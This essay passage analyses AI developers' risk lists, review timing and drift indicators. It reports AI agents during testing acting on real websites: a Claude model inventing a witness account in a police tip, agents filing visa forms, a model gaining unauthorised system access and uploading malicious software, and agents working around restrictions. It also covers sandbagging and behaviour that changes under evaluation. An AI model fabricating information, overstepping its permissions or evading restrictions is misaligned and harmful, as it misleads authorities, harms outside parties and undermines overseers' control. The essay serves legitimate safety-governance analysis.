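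FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. All four patterns can occur without an agent scheming against its overseers, and the method does not cover an agent that does. According to *Strengths & Weaknesses* on FRAM's website, the method provides analysts with "clues where to look, but not with answers", and the patterns are also best read as clues.

### Who may widen use, and who may narrow it

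The STECA results are better supported because they concern the public documents themselves. Those documents allow an executive-level safety officer to authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. They also describe a power to pause, restrict or reroute a model's use if confidence in it drops far enough, but Carlucci and colleagues conclude that they don't name anyone who holds that power.

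In their own table of responsibilities, the same officer also makes "scaling decisions", which can restrict the scope of deployment as well as authorise it. The gap, a little narrower than the summary suggests, is that no named person has the job of pulling back a model that is already in use.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, is a partial exception. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development of its systems whenever it thinks that is appropriate. But the notice of the change does not assign the decision to a particular role, and pausing development is different from taking an agent away from employees who rely on it. Someone at a company may well have the authority to do that without the public knowing. OpenAI's pause on some internal work with Astra shows that a company can narrow internal use quickly.

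The documents describe the mechanisms that enforce access limits, command rules and sandboxes, but not who writes and maintains the policies behind them. This gap bears more directly on drift because reviewers judge one change at a time. Forty exceptions could each be acceptable but unacceptable together, and no one has been publicly identified as responsible for noticing.

### Indicators that could reveal drift

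Carlucci and colleagues propose that companies periodically report operational figures, including:

- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandboxes;
- the volume of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, with sampled checks of review quality;
- the delay from an alert to an intervention.

They also want companies to report how much agent activity the monitoring covers. Because details could help an attacker, companies would publish only aggregated or redacted figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence. They note that current AI regulation does not generally require companies to disclose such information.

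These figures are close to Leveson's leading indicators if each one tests a stated assumption. For example, a hypothetical company's risk list might include an agent damaging the company's codebase. The company considers this risk acceptable because its model scores below the capability threshold, exceptions are temporary, a person reads every change properly, and staff can respond to an alert before a suspect change goes live.

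| | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score on the capability test | Below threshold | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| Open exceptions | 12 | 25 | 41 |
| Median age of an open exception | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Agent-written changes per week | 400 | 700 | 1,100 |
| Reviewer hours per week | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Review time available per change | 30 minutes | 17 minutes | 11 minutes |
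| Median delay from alert to intervention | 2 hours | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| Median time before a change goes live | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |

The model has not changed, so checking only the list of capabilities would give the same result in July as in January, but the assumptions behind the entry have weakened or failed. The age of the exceptions suggests that temporary permissions are becoming permanent, although their number might have grown because the company hired more engineers. By July, staff typically respond to an alert three hours after a change has gone live. This is the clearest warning in the table because it compares two measured times and doesn't require anyone to judge how much delay is too much.

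The fall in review time is harder to interpret. Eleven minutes may be enough if the changes have become smaller or the automated tests have improved. To help find out, the company could have an expert re-examine a sample of accepted changes, or insert harmless test defects and count how many the reviewers catch.

Staff can also make some of these figures look better by weakening the safeguards. If they delete the alerts that take longest to investigate, the median delay falls. The company would need to record every deleted alert and changed threshold alongside the delays.

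Suppose the same company gives its employees a much stronger model on 1 August. The operational figures might not change that day. The exceptions would be no older, reviewers would have the same number of hours, and the new model's behaviour might not trigger the existing alerts. A new capability test could show the change immediately. To catch both gradual drift and sudden changes like this one, the company would need to track the operational figures continuously, and repeat the capability test and test the monitoring before each model change.

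## Unintended actions on live websites during AI testing

A capability test can cause harm if the agent being tested can reach the outside world. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described actions Claude models took on real websites while the company tested or used them internally. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of these sites.

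Anthropic sorted the cases into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms when Claude should not have, getting around restrictions on outside data, and getting around restrictions on one of Claude's own tools. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

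The largest known group of cases is 20 visa applications that AI agents filed on a State Department website. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and 19 to August, and reports that none had been processed when they were discovered. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the forms were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice environments failed to load.

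### The Philadelphia tip

Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page, about an unsolved homicide, included a Philadelphia police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. But the page did not describe a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on the company's report.

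According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs after 72 days, on 28 September, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. They called the delay "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

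Anthropic described the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. That seems right for the tip, but the safeguard that worked was the police website's. If a detective had received the message, they could have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". It also notified each agency involved, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training. Cross reports that the White House's AI task force responded by telling AI companies to immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents, and called this requirement "not optional".

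### The closest published category

Anthropic's formal risk policy concentrates on catastrophic harm and had no obvious place for a false tip. The company's 2025 pilot risk report, for example, covered only the risk that its frontier models would act autonomously in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. It excluded other misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. The false tip was outside this scope both because it came from a small model and because it ended up marked as spam rather than contributing to a catastrophe.

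System cards, the documents Anthropic publishes with each new model, come closer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises one such card, including monitoring results for Claude Mythos Preview. Restriction circumvention occurred in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses), and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. Anthropic therefore already had names for much of what happened on the live websites and was counting such behaviour in at least one model.

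A low rate can still produce many incidents. If circumvention occurred once in every 10,000 completions, the top of the published range, someone reading 1,000 random completions would have about a 10% chance of seeing a case, while 100 million completions would contain about 10,000 cases. Most would probably be harmless, but readers can't tell from a percentage in a system card how many involve somebody else's website.

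Anthropic's instructions to Haiku were in effect a small risk list. They barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying anything, giving out personal data or making destructive submissions. Whoever wrote them had evidently thought about what could go wrong on a live website, but did not forbid submitting forms in general, which is a common way of affecting one. Because the pages were chosen at random, the writer could not have checked the rules against each page. An instruction to read pages but send nothing would have covered the police form even if nobody had foreseen it, though it would also have prevented many of the tasks the test was meant to produce.

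### Catastrophic harm and the strongest models

One explanation for the gap is that companies write their lists for catastrophes caused by their most capable models, so minor harm by a small model gets little attention. This fits the Philadelphia case well. Defenders of the lists can answer that the omission is sensible, because covering every nuisance an agent might cause would leave staff less time for the dangers that could kill people.

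More serious incidents earlier in the year don't fit this explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. Willison (2026), who called such tests "a spectacularly risky business", reports that the package ran on 15 real systems before other scanners had it removed.

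These were strong models, and AI companies commonly include hacking on their lists of dangers. Anthropic was running the tests because it took that danger seriously. A focus on catastrophic harm may explain why nobody had planned for a false tip, but it can't explain why hacking tests reached real companies.

### Testing as a source of hazard

The other explanation is that companies treat testing as a safeguard and so pay too little attention to the harm it can do. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that these tests usually inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards to release with it, so the test comes before the safeguards. The models in the hacking incidents ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out, because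 a pre-release evaluation is meant to show what a model can do without them.

Testers turn off safeguards because they may otherwise never discover what the model could do if those safeguards failed. But this means that a model may be least restricted during testing, so preventing harm depends on isolating the test environment. In the hacking incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

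Agents may also behave worse in tests than in ordinary use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially improved the results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill may therefore ignore a warning it would obey in ordinary use. This is only indirect evidence about Claude's actions on live websites, because those tests had different purposes.

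Anthropic tried to limit the hazards of testing by using sandboxes and giving Haiku a list of forbidden actions. The Decoder reports that the company also responded to the hacking incidents by beginning a review on 23 July and pausing all its cyber evaluations. The 19 visa applications followed in August. The pause covered only cyber evaluations, but the hazard of an agent acting on a real system was also present in tests unrelated to hacking.

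A later safeguard has a similar limitation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check that looks for a model aggressively probing or escaping its test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The check directly addresses the hacking incidents, but it would probably not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because Haiku was supposed to be on the internet and had no sandbox to escape from.

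A risk list that treats testing as a source of hazard would therefore need at least two entries. For a test that is supposed to be sealed, staff could try to reach an outside address before each run and cancel the run if they succeed. This check takes little effort and might have caught the faulty connection in the hacking tests. For a test that needs the live web, staff would have to decide which actions the agent may take on other people's sites and enforce those limits in software as well as in the instructions.

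### Reviews and detection

Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. More frequent reports would not have revealed the Philadelphia tip unless someone had also searched the test logs. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that Anthropic found the new cases during a review of its models' activity that began in July. An incident had therefore prompted the review, as critics of fixed lists recommend, but the search took months to find the tip.

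In the earlier formula for a review with a trigger, *d + L − s/r*, this delay is part of *d*, the time staff need to notice and respond. A trigger saves little time if nobody reads the log entry for the event that should set it off. The visa applications are the clearest example. If somebody had noticed the May application and found its cause, the company could have fixed the fault before August and perhaps prevented 19 of the 20 applications.

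### Drift or plain error

By the standard applied to the Zeebrugge disaster, drift would require a series of labour-saving or cost-saving steps toward danger. There is no evidence of such steps here, though they are easy to imagine. Testers might have begun with copies of websites, allowed a few live pages because the copies were unrealistic, and then opened the rest of the web because maintaining a list of approved pages was tedious.

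Simple design or configuration errors explain the incidents at least as well as drift does. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the hacking tests online, practice environments failed to load before the visa applications, and the instructions to Haiku did not mention forms. The rise from one visa application in May to 19 in August could reflect a trend or a single large batch of tests in August. Nobody can tell whether the rate changed without knowing the number of test runs in each month.

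Normalization of deviance does not fit well either, because Anthropic could not have come to accept a false tip that it did not know about until September. The lack of complaints may still have encouraged the company to keep running the tests, but that is a failure to detect harm and did not require the company to relax any standard.

Configuration errors explain how an agent reached a real website better than they explain what it did there. Anthropic first classified the hacking incidents as operational errors, arguing that the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. But in its September assessment, it called the models' actions misaligned, though narrow in scope, and thought them unlikely in ordinary use. When researchers edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real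 harm but still took offensive actions.

The persistence that Anthropic described in October somewhat resembles a worker's shortcut, because the agent finds an easier route to the result it was asked for. Training could steadily push models toward such shortcuts if it rewards finishing tasks more reliably than stopping. But unlike a changed habit on a ferry, a shortcut in one test run does not by itself make the next run start closer to the boundary. To establish drift in the models, Anthropic would have to show that the behaviour becomes more common from one version to the next under the same test conditions.

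Drift is perhaps more likely once live access returns. Tests on a sealed copy of the web are less realistic, and an agent tested only on copies will first encounter real websites when customers use it, so testers will have good reasons to ask for exceptions. If Anthropic records the date, scope and reason for each exception, it can see whether access is gradually widening. The public record of the 2026 incidents does not establish whether access was widening in this way.

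## Company lists of dangerous capabilities

Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which contains its list of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, revised it in April 2025, and said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. Neither company waits for a set date to change its list, so these lists are less fixed than the argument from drift assumes. Both companies also need rules for when to check their models against the list, and those rules can delay checks even when the list is new.

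A company's list of dangerous capabilities has four parts that can change separately. A category names a kind of danger, such as biological weapons. A threshold sets the level at which the company treats the danger as serious. Safeguards are what the company plans or promises to do at that level, and timing rules determine when it has to check. A company can keep the same category for years while changing its threshold, safeguards and timing rules.

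### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

The table follows the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | Effective date | Days since last version | Main changes | Part of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version | All |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Added a threshold for AI research; stopped treating self-replication as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards; doubled the evaluation interval; made safeguards less specific | All |
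| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two | Threshold |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Excluded two kinds of insider from a security standard | Safeguard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite; separated company plans from recommendations for the industry; introduced Risk Reports | All |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Redefined the AI research threshold | Threshold |
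| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Gave an oversight body more power over outside review | Oversight |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; revised the triggers for extra analyses | Threshold, timing |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Redefined the AI research threshold again; let Risk Reports describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Threshold, timing |

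The gaps range from 27 to 392 days and follow no schedule. Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026, 147 days after that version took effect.

Anthropic can correct its wording within weeks. Readers of version 3.0 noticed that its AI research threshold could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the rate of progress 37 days after that version took effect. The American regulators Rasmussen described needed six to ten years to produce detailed rules, so the revision time *L* in the earlier formula can be much shorter for a company that writes its own rules.

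Versions 2.0 and 3.0 made the largest changes. Version 2.0 stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required Anthropic to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because the company's best tests were changing too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Version 3.0 changed what the company promises to do when a model crosses a threshold.

Some smaller revisions were also substantive. Under version 2.2, which Anthropic called minor, one of the company's security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. The company reasoned that people were more likely to misuse a model by getting around its safeguards than by stealing it. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews, but it did not change the dangers or the thresholds.

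It can be hard to tell whether a revision makes the list stricter. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crossed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons if it could significantly help a team with expert backing make a weapon capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the current wording, the model has to do more. It must be able to replace scarce expertise, so that a well-funded team no longer needs to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. But the weapon's potential damage now only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, which by itself makes the threshold easier to cross.

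### An evaluation that was three days late

Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months. One round finished three days late, and version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the extra days had let its staff improve elicitation (getting a model to perform at its best in a test) and that a longer interval would avoid rushed work. According to the changelog, quarterly deadlines had also made staff favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

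A three-day overrun alone would justify a few extra days, not another three months. The argument about quality is stronger. In the same review, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Tests that omit these techniques may underestimate what the model can do.

In the earlier example of a list entry, the model could work alone for five hours, the entry held up to eight, the model gained half an hour a month, and a revision took three months. With accurate tests, the entry is never stale under quarterly reviews but can be stale for three months under six-monthly ones. Now suppose that hurried quarterly tests miss an hour and a half of the model's ability. The true margin is then an hour and a half, which the model uses up in three months. The review interval and the revision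 together take six months, so the entry can be stale for three months, as it can under six-monthly reviews with accurate tests. The longer interval is better only if the hurried tests miss more than an hour and a half.

Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how much its hurried tests had missed, but it said it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. This somewhat weakens its case for the longer interval. If the quarterly tests were nearly right, doubling the interval gained little accuracy and allowed more time for things to change between tests.

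Version 2.0 also stopped specifying the size of the required safety margin. The earlier version had required Anthropic to design its evaluations with a sixfold buffer in scaling between the tested model and a dangerous one. Anthropic had not done this in one domain, and it concluded that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. That is probably true, since a cautious assessor would have badly mispredicted the effect of new scaffolding in 2026. Still, the same revision both lengthened the testing interval and removed the fixed margin.

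### A threshold that depends on use

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has called the entries on its list "capability or usage" thresholds. The four thresholds cover help with known kinds of biological and chemical weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development in key fields, including AI.

The misalignment threshold depends heavily on how AI systems are used. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act on their own and conceal what they are doing. The threshold concerns whether such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, Anthropic expects this mainly inside AI companies, where models could interfere with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their safety.

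A company could cross this threshold with last year's model by connecting it to more company systems and checking its work less. Rasmussen described this kind of drift, and an ordinary capability test would not detect it. The entry is therefore a good answer to the objection that company lists cover only what a model can do.

But the threshold has no numbers, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much reliance counts as heavy or how much access counts as extensive, and two careful employees might disagree. The operational figures that Carlucci and colleagues proposed, such as the number of open exceptions to permissions, would make the entry easier to apply. They would also show when a company is approaching the threshold, which the current wording does not.

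### When Anthropic has to look again

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports. Between reports, version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish an extra analysis within 30 days in two situations. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it determines that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated R&D than all of those models.

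The rule for public models applies when Anthropic deploys a more capable model, so wider use alone would not trigger it, even if a million more customers started using an agent or gave it access to their bank accounts. New scaffolding alone probably would not trigger it either, because the model would already be in use.

The rule for internal models is less clear, because it concerns risk rather than capability. An existing model could pose a greater risk if it were given much wider access. But Anthropic compares it with all the models it has already analysed, which may include the same model under its old permissions. On a strict reading, the rule would not apply, because a model cannot be riskier than itself. It would be more sensible to compare the present risk with the published analysis, and Anthropic could adopt that reading by adding a sentence to the rule. Even then, the 30 days would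 begin only after someone at the company determined that the risk had grown.

An earlier version of the policy, 2.0, dealt more directly with improvements made after training. It required a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, even if the underlying model had not changed, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a combined measure of computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Under the current policy, assessment of such improvements generally waits for the next Risk Report unless a model-based trigger applies.

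A change can go almost seven months before a report covers it. If it happens the day after a report's coverage date, that report may leave it out. The report may be published up to 30 days after that date, and the next one may come six months later. Before version 3.4, reports had to cover public models as of publication, so the longest wait was about six months. Anthropic changed the rule so that staff could be thorough without having to add last-minute developments, though a report may still include more recent information. The new rule is reasonable for a long document, but it makes extra triggers more important.

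A safeguard can also fail unnoticed despite regular reporting. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. The gap affected safeguards against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the company revised its past assessment of that risk. The category and threshold were already on the company's list, so adding a new category would not have helped.

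### The threshold Anthropic kept rewriting

The threshold for automated AI R&D has caused the most trouble. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Version 3.4 has two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

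Doubling the rate means making two years' gains in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain in all. Over two such years the gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so the threshold requires an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than 18-fold.

In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that steady or slowing overall progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools. It excluded this case because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. Anthropic defined the threshold three times in five months and said that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

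Even with a settled definition, Anthropic and outside reviewers could not agree on when it had been met. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two of the company's Risk Reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

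Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the result was close. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated from the private report's figures that it was 1.97. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of roughly 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold at a factor of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

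METR published this review on 5 November, 113 days after the date the assessment covered. The same day, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that an independent group had found Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This comparison is simpler than the one in the policy, which also covers how much of the speed comes from automation.

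Five days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. According to Zinner, the company had added to an earlier version of the prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. The problem in that case was *d*, the time it takes to notice, and revising the list more often would not have shortened it. Using forecasts to decide that the threshold has been met is a sensible response, but it requires outsiders to trust some forecasts that Anthropic redacted.

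*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. The pause came 20 days after the prospectus, but this does not show that the threshold caused it.

### What OpenAI kept, split and removed

OpenAI's categories changed more visibly between 2023 and 2025. The table draws on the April 2025 framework and the comparison in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis of that revision.

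| December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Still tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Biological and chemical threats tracked; nuclear and radiological threats became a research category |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories |
| Persuasion | Removed |
| "Unknown unknowns", meaning dangers nobody had yet identified | Removed |
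| No separate entry | Sandbagging and undermining safeguards added as research categories |

OpenAI's research categories cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its five criteria for tracking. OpenAI promises to study these abilities and develop ways to measure them. One example is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a test than it would in real use. If testers find sandbagging, they are supposed to work around it or assume the highest ability the model might have.

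The criteria help explain why OpenAI leaves some dangers off the tracked list. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Persuasion might cause that much harm over time, but it would be hard to show that a model caused it, or that the harm was immediate or irreversible. Requiring dangers to be measurable also favours those that already have good tests. The research categories compensate for this only if someone moves a danger from them to the tracked list when the evidence is good enough. OpenAI says that it reviews the tracked categories periodically, or when it learns significant new information.

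*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that removing "unknown unknowns" was not a serious loss, even though the list is supposed to keep up with a general-purpose technology, because the category never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. A heading for dangers nobody has thought of gives testers nothing to measure. It could have made looking for those dangers somebody's job, but naming an employee and giving them time to look would work better.

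OpenAI's criteria also guard against normalization of deviance. OpenAI judges whether a danger is new by comparing it with what people could do without advanced AI, using tools such as those available in 2021, so it cannot treat an ability as harmless merely because last year's model had it too. Anthropic similarly compares a model's help with new weapons to a world with only the best models of 2023. These fixed dates keep the starting point from moving with each new model, even though they look outdated.

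Google DeepMind also changed its framework, introducing tracked levels in April 2026.

### The category that caught Astra

OpenAI's experience with Astra is the best evidence against the argument that company lists go stale. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Its definition of Critical was almost 16 months old when it assessed Astra's cyber capabilities, but the definition still worked. OpenAI needed only expert assessments and a few days of tests to reach a preliminary finding, which it announced the next day, 7 August 2026.

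One reason is that the definition describes what a model can do in the world and does not name a particular test or score. It also refers to a model with tools, so it covers gains from better scaffolding. OpenAI was also testing Astra during development, so the result did not have to wait for a release or a scheduled review.

The response was also quick. OpenAI added monitoring that extended to training and evaluation. Automated monitors read the model's reasoning and could call in security staff to interrupt risky activity. The company also planned to recommend controls to outside testers for their own work with the model. Testers needed such controls because a test can itself cause harm, as the incidents on live websites showed.

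OpenAI defined a category for Critical capabilities but left the safeguards for later. Its 2025 instruction for a model with such capabilities was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that OpenAI had not yet figured out its response to Critical capabilities. The company therefore knew about this gap long before Astra arrived.

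In August OpenAI paused only some of its work with Astra. This may have been consistent with its framework, because the company had not yet concluded that the model met the threshold and was introducing stricter controls at the same time. A reader of the 2025 text might still have expected a broader pause. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, two weeks after saying it was rewriting the framework. By November ARC Prize was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

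Astra is also only one success. The cybersecurity category did not prevent another unreleased OpenAI model from breaching Hugging Face, and the public is more likely to hear that a test caught a dangerous ability than that it missed one. But the Astra case does refute the claim that sudden advances always come too fast for a list. An old entry can catch a new danger in days if the category is broad, the threshold describes real abilities, and someone tests the model during development.

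Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so a similar advance there would not have crossed one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threat models. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks the company has to deal with them in practice. Anthropic does address cyber risks elsewhere and runs cyber evaluations. Still, its main list omits a hazard that OpenAI considered serious enough to halt development for. The companies differ here because they judge the severity differently, which has little to do with the age of either list.

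### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Both companies have also made their safeguards depend partly on what other developers do. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a section on marginal risk, the danger its own model adds to what already exists. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company promises in that case to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and to share information that supports this claim.

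OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards more protective than a competitor's limits a race to the bottom but still allows a large drop. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 9 out of 10 and a competitor released a comparable system with safeguards at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still keep its promise, even though its own model would be as dangerous as before. A competitor that had made the same promise could not have released at 3 while OpenAI was at 9. The clause therefore matters most when at least one developer has made no such promise, and the least careful developer then determines how far the others may lower their safeguards.

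Anthropic's change was larger. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, the company has separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

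Anthropic replaced the old commitment with three that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those over the threshold for automated AI R&D.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
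| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall safety, with delays if needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

In the table, Anthropic does not promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, although competitive pressure is strongest then. One such competitor removes the duty to delay in the second row. Missing evidence has much the same effect, because both promises to delay apply only if Anthropic is confident about what its competitors are doing. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and it did pause releases in November, but a decision to pause is easier to reverse than a published rule.

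### Learning and competitive pressure

The companies say their revisions reflect what they have learned, and much of the record supports them. Anthropic disclosed that one evaluation was late and that its tests had left out some techniques. It added thresholds as well as removing them, strengthened outside review, and began to disclose when it redacts a public report. If Anthropic had only wanted weaker rules, it would have had little reason to declare in November that it had met its own threshold.

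Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argues that competition can improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy good practices that attract staff and customers to a competitor. Amodei reports that when recruits chose Anthropic for a particular practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies nearly always became more interested in it. He has an obvious stake in this account, and he concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

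GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gives qualified support to the 2026 rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its researchers argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. They value the transparency of the new reports, though these still rely largely on what the company says about itself, and they worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They think that whether the rewrite does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

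*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is much less trusting. It says OpenAI ignored its 2023 promise to have qualified independent parties audit its evaluations, and that the 2025 framework provides for outside review only when the company thinks a deployment warrants it. It calls the new wording weaker but more honest, which is close to GovAI's view of Anthropic. However, it concludes that the framework is too weak to constrain OpenAI and that the company abandons promises when they become inconvenient.

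Honesty is a gain, but a promise that a company might break still has some value. Breaking it in public is embarrassing, employees can object, and journalists can compare the promise with what the company does. Removing the promise removes these pressures too. GovAI's argument is therefore strongest for promises that a company was certain to break, and weaker for those it might have kept under pressure.

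The timing of Anthropic's rewrite fits competitive pressure as an explanation. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its AI research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the commitment attached to such thresholds. But people also discover most of the problems with a rule when they are about to apply it, so learning would explain some of the timing too. The July redefinition could likewise reflect either pressure or learning. It narrowed the threshold a week before the date on which Anthropic assessed its models for the August report, yet Anthropic declared the narrower threshold met in November.

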